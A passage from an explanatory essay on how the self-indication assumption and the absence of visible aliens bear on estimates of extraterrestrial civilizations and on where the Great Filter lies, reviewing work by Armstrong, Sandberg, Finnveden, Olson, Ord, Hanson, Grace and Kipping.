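Updating on the self-indication assumption raises the expected density only sevenfold, but it reduces the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to less than one in a million, before accounting for the fact that we see no sign of aliens. Neither Armstrong nor Sandberg and colleagues report the updated probability, but it follows from their distributions.

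The factors other than f_l typically multiply to a few thousand, so f_l must be below about 10⁻¹³ for N to be below 10⁻¹⁰. SIA weights each scenario by its density, so a scenario with an f_l of 10⁻¹³ loses almost all of its probability. Most of the 38% belongs to scenarios in which f_l is far lower. These scenarios contributed practically nothing to the expected density, so losing them barely affects it.

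The chance of being alone in the galaxy drops from 52% to less than 1%. The median of N rises from 0.32 to a few hundred thousand, about a millionfold, while the mean rises by a factor of 32.

The same happens with a more pessimistic prior. With the median at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ origins of life per planet, you start out about 96% sure that we are alone in the observable universe. After the update, that probability is again below one in a million.

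M multiplies the expected density of civilizations, not the chance that there is another one anywhere in the visible universe. The update raises that chance from 62% to nearly 100% with the paper's prior, and from about 4% to nearly 100% with the pessimistic prior. One reader suggested to Armstrong that a sevenfold update could turn a 10% chance of company in the visible universe into a 70% chance, and Armstrong agreed, but this applies the multiplier to the chance instead of the density.

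Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran the 2018 distributions with a weaker update. They reject the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that life on Earth is no evidence of how easily life starts, because we could not have observed anything else. If a coin lands heads many times in a row, you judge whether it is fair by asking how probable that run was before the tosses, even though it has already happened. Baak and Snoek want to treat humanity's existence the same way, though they acknowledge that this use of the argument is disputed.

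They therefore discard every scenario in which the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, including humanity, is below 0.051. In those scenarios, the chance of even one civilization is less than 5%. This cuts their estimate of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. (They start from 26% instead of 38%, apparently because they too read the standard deviation of 50 as natural logarithms.) Their chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%, whereas SIA lowers it to below 1%. Their cutoff has less effect than SIA because it removes nearly lifeless universes but gives a universe with a billion civilizations no more extra weight than one with ten. In that respect it resembles the selection step that Brewer, Lewis and Goodman add for Alice.

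Even the weaker update depends on counting only the observable universe. As in Alice's case, it disappears if there are so many planets that some civilization almost certainly exists no matter how rare life is. SIA still favors the hypothesis that life is common even then.

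## The empty sky and the Great Filter

Our evidence about other civilizations includes both our own existence and the absence of any sign of them, which Sandberg and colleagues call the Fermi observation. Armstrong finds that in most situations the Fermi observation changes the population estimate much more than our existence does.

### Existence against silence

Our existence multiplies the prior for the density ρ by ρ itself. Finding N planets without a civilization multiplies it by (1 − ρ)ᴺ, the probability that all N would be empty. Armstrong's example starts with a uniform prior, whose mean is 1/2. Our existence raises the mean to 2/3, and observing that Mars is dead lowers it back to 1/2. We can count our existence only once, but each additional dead planet lowers the mean further. After 100 dead planets, the mean is about 2%, compared with about 1% if we ignore our existence.

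The two updates matter in different parts of the range. Suppose you know of a million empty planets. Our existence favors a ρ of one in a thousand over one in a billion by a million to one, but the empty planets favor the lower value by more than 10⁴³⁰ to one. Between one in a billion and one in a trillion, our existence still favors the higher value by a thousand to one, while the empty planets barely distinguish the two because a million empty planets are almost certain under either. So the empty sky puts an upper limit on ρ at roughly 1/N, where N is the number of known empty planets, and SIA pushes your beliefs up toward that limit.

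How low the limit is depends on how many planets we can count as empty. Astronomers can't inspect them one by one, so Sandberg and colleagues tried four versions of the evidence:

| Evidence | Mean number of civilizations in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization using most of its galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 19 million | 66% | 54% |
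| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 78,000 | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 99.6% | 85% |

SIA raises the mean population per galaxy by a factor of 32. The survey of galaxies and the sample of stars each lower it by a smaller factor. The evidence from the empty sky far outweighs the evidence from our existence only if you assume that some civilizations would have spread to our neighborhood, in which case the mean falls by a factor of almost 400 million. Armstrong assumes this because he thinks travel between stars, and even between galaxies, is comparatively easy, so advanced aliens would stay at home only if they all agreed to.

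Armstrong's own estimate is cruder. He takes the Fermi observation to mean that there is less than one civilization per galaxy, and discards every simulated case above that. The remaining cases have a mean of 0.027 civilizations per galaxy, or one in every 37 galaxies. Updating on our existence multiplies this mean by M, which is about 21 for these cases, so he ends up expecting 0.56 civilizations per galaxy, or roughly one in every two galaxies.

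The empty sky makes most hypotheses much less probable, so Armstrong expects the largest relative gains in probability for those it doesn't count against. One is the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens are common but hide from us. He gives it a low prior because it requires powerful beings to manipulate what we observe, and it becomes less likely the more carefully we look. Another is that advanced life has only recently become possible. This is hard to square with the average Earth-like planet being about 1.8 billion years older than ours, but it would make sense if life had to pass through several stages on different planets before it reached Earth.

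Neither kind of evidence favors a hypothesis on which life needs a rare kind of planet over one on which life is simply hard to start, because both kinds depend only on the overall probability per planet, however you divide it into steps.

### Why others call the same update strong

Lukas Finnveden's 2019 post *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* uses nearly the same prior as Armstrong, but is more pessimistic about the origin of life, and describes the anthropic update as very strong. Finnveden assumes that civilizations can spread at 80% of the speed of light and defines the Fermi observation as the fact that none has reached the Milky Way. Under SIA, other civilizations will on average have colonized 95% of the universe within our reach by the time we get there.

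This doesn't contradict Armstrong, who measures the change in a mean, while Finnveden looks at the whole distribution. To see the difference, take the log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 again, and suppose that we know of 10²⁰ empty planets:

| | Empty sky only | Empty sky and our existence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ρ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Median of ρ | about 10⁻⁶⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Chance that another 10²⁰ planets include a civilization | 0.4% | 50% |

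The mean population rises by a factor of about 180 and the median by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. The probability that anyone lives in the next region of space rises from very low to about one half.

In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) derives a formula for this situation. He considers civilizations that expand in all directions at speed v, and starts with a log-uniform prior for how often they appear. If they appeared too often, one would have overrun our galaxy before we evolved. If they are very rare, civilizations like ours are presumably rare too, and SIA counts against that.

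Ships can have reached us only from a fraction v³/c³ of the region from which light can have reached us, where c is the speed of light. The two pressures settle on an appearance rate that would, on average, have put one civilization in the smaller region. The larger region should then contain c³/v³, so we should expect c³/v³ − 1 civilizations that we could see but that haven't arrived. The chance that at least one is visible is

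1 − v³/c³.

At half the speed of light this is 87.5%, with seven expected, and at 80% of the speed of light it is 49%. Olson's model implies that life will eventually fill most of the universe even if a complete survey of the sky found nothing. In the model, expansion at half the speed of light leaves less than 5% of space untouched on average.

Olson is wary of how little the answer depends on anything else. The details of cosmology don't affect it, and the estimated appearance rate narrows to a range of about three orders of magnitude no matter how wide the prior was. He compares this to the presumptuous philosopher's certainty and considers SIA the weakest part of the argument.

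### The filter and where it lies

Nothing in our past universe appears to have become a civilization that spreads visibly across space. From this, the economist Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, must make it extremely improbable for dead matter to give rise to such a civilization. The obstacle may lie in one or more of the steps behind us, such as the first self-replicating molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction or tool-using animals with big brains. It may also lie between our present stage and expansion into space. If the early steps were easy, our own prospects are bleak, so Hanson thinks that finding aliens would probably be bad news.

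The history of life on Earth is a poor guide to which steps were hard. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, whose expected times run from 0.01 hours for the easiest to 100 hours for the hardest. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the three hardest take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes hardly any longer than one that normally takes 1. Life may therefore have appeared early on Earth even if it was extremely unlikely to appear.

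SIA does, however, bear on the early steps. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that it puts the filter ahead of us. SIA gives more weight to worlds with many observers at our stage, and so to worlds where the early steps are easy. It doesn't bear on how hard the later steps are, because what happens to a civilization afterwards doesn't affect how many reach our stage. But the sky is empty, so some step must be very hard, and if the early steps are easy, it must be a later one.

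Hanson retold the argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. In the first world the filter comes before life, in the second before intelligence, and in the third before space colonization. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three planets reach it in the third world. If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the third world from 1/3 to 3/5. Hanson already accepted SIA because it blocks the usual doomsday argument, so he drastically increased his estimate of the risk of human extinction.

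With a more realistic filter, the effect is enormous:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | one in a billion | 1 |
| Chance that a civilization at our stage spreads | 1 | one in a billion |
| Probability before SIA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability after SIA | about one in a billion | almost 1 |

Both hypotheses give a planet the same one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization that spreads, so the empty sky isn't evidence for either over the other. SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter over an early one by a billion. The expected number of civilizations at our stage only doubles, from about half of all planets to nearly all of them, as in the presumptuous philosopher's case. But our own chance of spreading to the stars falls from 1/2 to about two in a billion, so SIA can make our prospects much worse even when M is small.

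Rejecting SIA may not remove the reason to expect a late filter. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of a thesis on the subject, Grace argues that SSA also tends to favor a late filter. If the reference class includes our descendants, this is the doomsday argument again, and its strength depends on which descendants you include.

### How much room the prior leaves

Sandberg and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about our future. They find that the empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. They argue that the early steps are far more uncertain than the later ones, so the evidence mostly changes the estimates for the early steps. Across the four versions of the evidence, the median estimate of the fraction of habitable planets where life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate of a civilization's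 lifetime falls by a factor of 2 at most.

They add that this would change if the uncertainty about the early steps were less than about seven orders of magnitude. They don't apply SIA, but it has much the same effect as reducing that uncertainty, because it nearly eliminates the scenarios in which life hardly ever starts. Their conclusion is therefore sound for someone who treats the empty sky as the only evidence, but not for someone who also accepts SIA.

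SIA can favor a late filter only if the filter has some prior probability. The distributions in Sandberg and colleagues make at least one intelligent civilization in a hundred detectable, so they give a late filter little probability. Finnveden left out severe late filters because if civilizations practically never spread, nothing we do will affect the distant universe. This is why Finnveden's analysis ends with a colonized universe and Grace's with one where almost no civilization spreads, although both use SIA.

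*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows how the effect depends on the prior. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand across the cosmos. The empty sky limits how often expanding civilizations appear, which is q times the rate at which civilizations reach our stage. If q is ten times lower, civilizations can reach our stage ten times as often. With a log-uniform prior for that rate, SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q.

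If you initially think a q of 50% and a q of 0.5% are equally likely, you will end up favoring the lower value by 100 to 1. If you initially think every value from 1% to 100% is equally likely, the mean of q falls only from about 50% to 21%, which is worse but far from certain doom. The shift in the earlier example is a billionfold because that prior gives a probability of 1/2 to a q of one in a billion.

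A low q could have a harmless cause, such as a general loss of interest in expansion. But Olson and Ord find that if q is the product of several independent chances, one for each challenge that every civilization faces, SIA makes you more pessimistic about all of them, including the chance of survival. No survey of the sky would reverse this pessimism. Beginning to expand would reverse it completely, but by then we would already have passed the challenges.

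The same reasoning favors low expansion speeds, because they leave more room for civilizations like ours to arise. If you start with even odds between a maximum speed of 10% and 90% of the speed of light, you should become 99.9% confident of the lower one. Olson and Ord treat this as a test of the whole approach. If the approach is right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars at 20% of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds begin to look practical, that would also discredit the gloomy forecast for humanity.

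### Replies to Grace's argument

Armstrong first accepted the argument that SIA makes a later filter more likely, then published a rebuttal. He imagined two worlds with an earlier filter and two with a later one, all equally likely. In each pair, one world had twice as many human-level civilizations as the other. SIA favors the more populous world in each pair, but the total probability of a later filter stays at 1/2. With other priors, he could lower that probability.

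A commenter objected that even the later filters in this example come before intelligence, so none of the worlds has a filter ahead of us. Grace replied that SIA favors a late filter for a universe of any given size, though you can always cancel this effect by making the early-filter worlds bigger. Her reply seems right, since there is no obvious reason why worlds with early filters should have more planets.

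Armstrong also described a universe with no filter, in which life takes billions of years to develop and civilizations everywhere are reaching our level now. SIA favors this universe too, but another commenter noted that it requires civilizations to become common almost exactly now. Armstrong conceded that SIA probably makes a late filter more likely overall. He expected the effect to be minor, but it is minor only if the prior gives severe late filters very little probability.

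*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises another objection, that we know exactly which planet we are on. Any hypothesis that includes us includes us once in our region of space, so SIA seems to give no reason to prefer one such hypothesis over another. The post's author later withdrew the objection. The objection compares "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", and so assumes that you exist on Earth, which an early filter makes improbable.

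The most serious reply to Grace's argument also relies on SIA. A civilization that spread across many galaxies could simulate vast numbers of people in our apparent situation. If it simulated a trillion times as many as could ever live on unsimulated planets, SIA would favor that scenario over Grace's by a trillion to one, other things being equal. The simulation scenario requires some civilization to have made it through the filter. In a comment on *Very Bad News*, a reader notes that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom largely dismiss Grace's conclusion for this reason.

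The simulation argument offers little reassurance about our future. Simulating an early civilization takes much less computation than simulating one that fills the galaxies, so most simulations would presumably stop before their inhabitants spread far. And if we assume for practical purposes that we are not in a simulation, the simulated people no longer count and Grace's argument applies in full.

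### Technology that suppresses observers

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (June 2026), the astronomer Kipping drew a different conclusion from SIA and the empty sky. He models self-spreading technology, such as probes that copy themselves, that leaves the regions it reaches unable to produce observers like us. He calls these infections. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, only one galaxy in a million needs to have launched one for half of the universe to be infected by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

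Kipping argues that if such infections were impossible, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which is not what we see. People who accept SIA therefore need something that suppresses observers, as infections would. He assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the rate λ at which infections start. The number of observers in uninfected space is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed of spread and the time available. That number is greatest when about 63% of the universe is infected, because civilizations are rarer if infections are less common, and too little uninfected space is left for them if infections are more common.

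Kipping acknowledges that mechanisms other than infection could do this, and SIA gives a reason to prefer them. An infection removes places where observers could arise, while a universe whose civilizations all stay at home looks just as empty and has room for many more observers. The infections would also have to be hard to see from a distance. Otherwise, Olson's formula implies that about a thousand should be in view if they spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

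Even if such technology exists, λ is only the overall rate at which it is launched, so it doesn't determine how many civilizations there are. If only one civilization in a billion launches an infection, rather than all of them, the same λ allows a billion times as many civilizations at our stage, and SIA favors that case by a factor of a billion. That again makes it very unlikely that a civilization like ours will ever spread.
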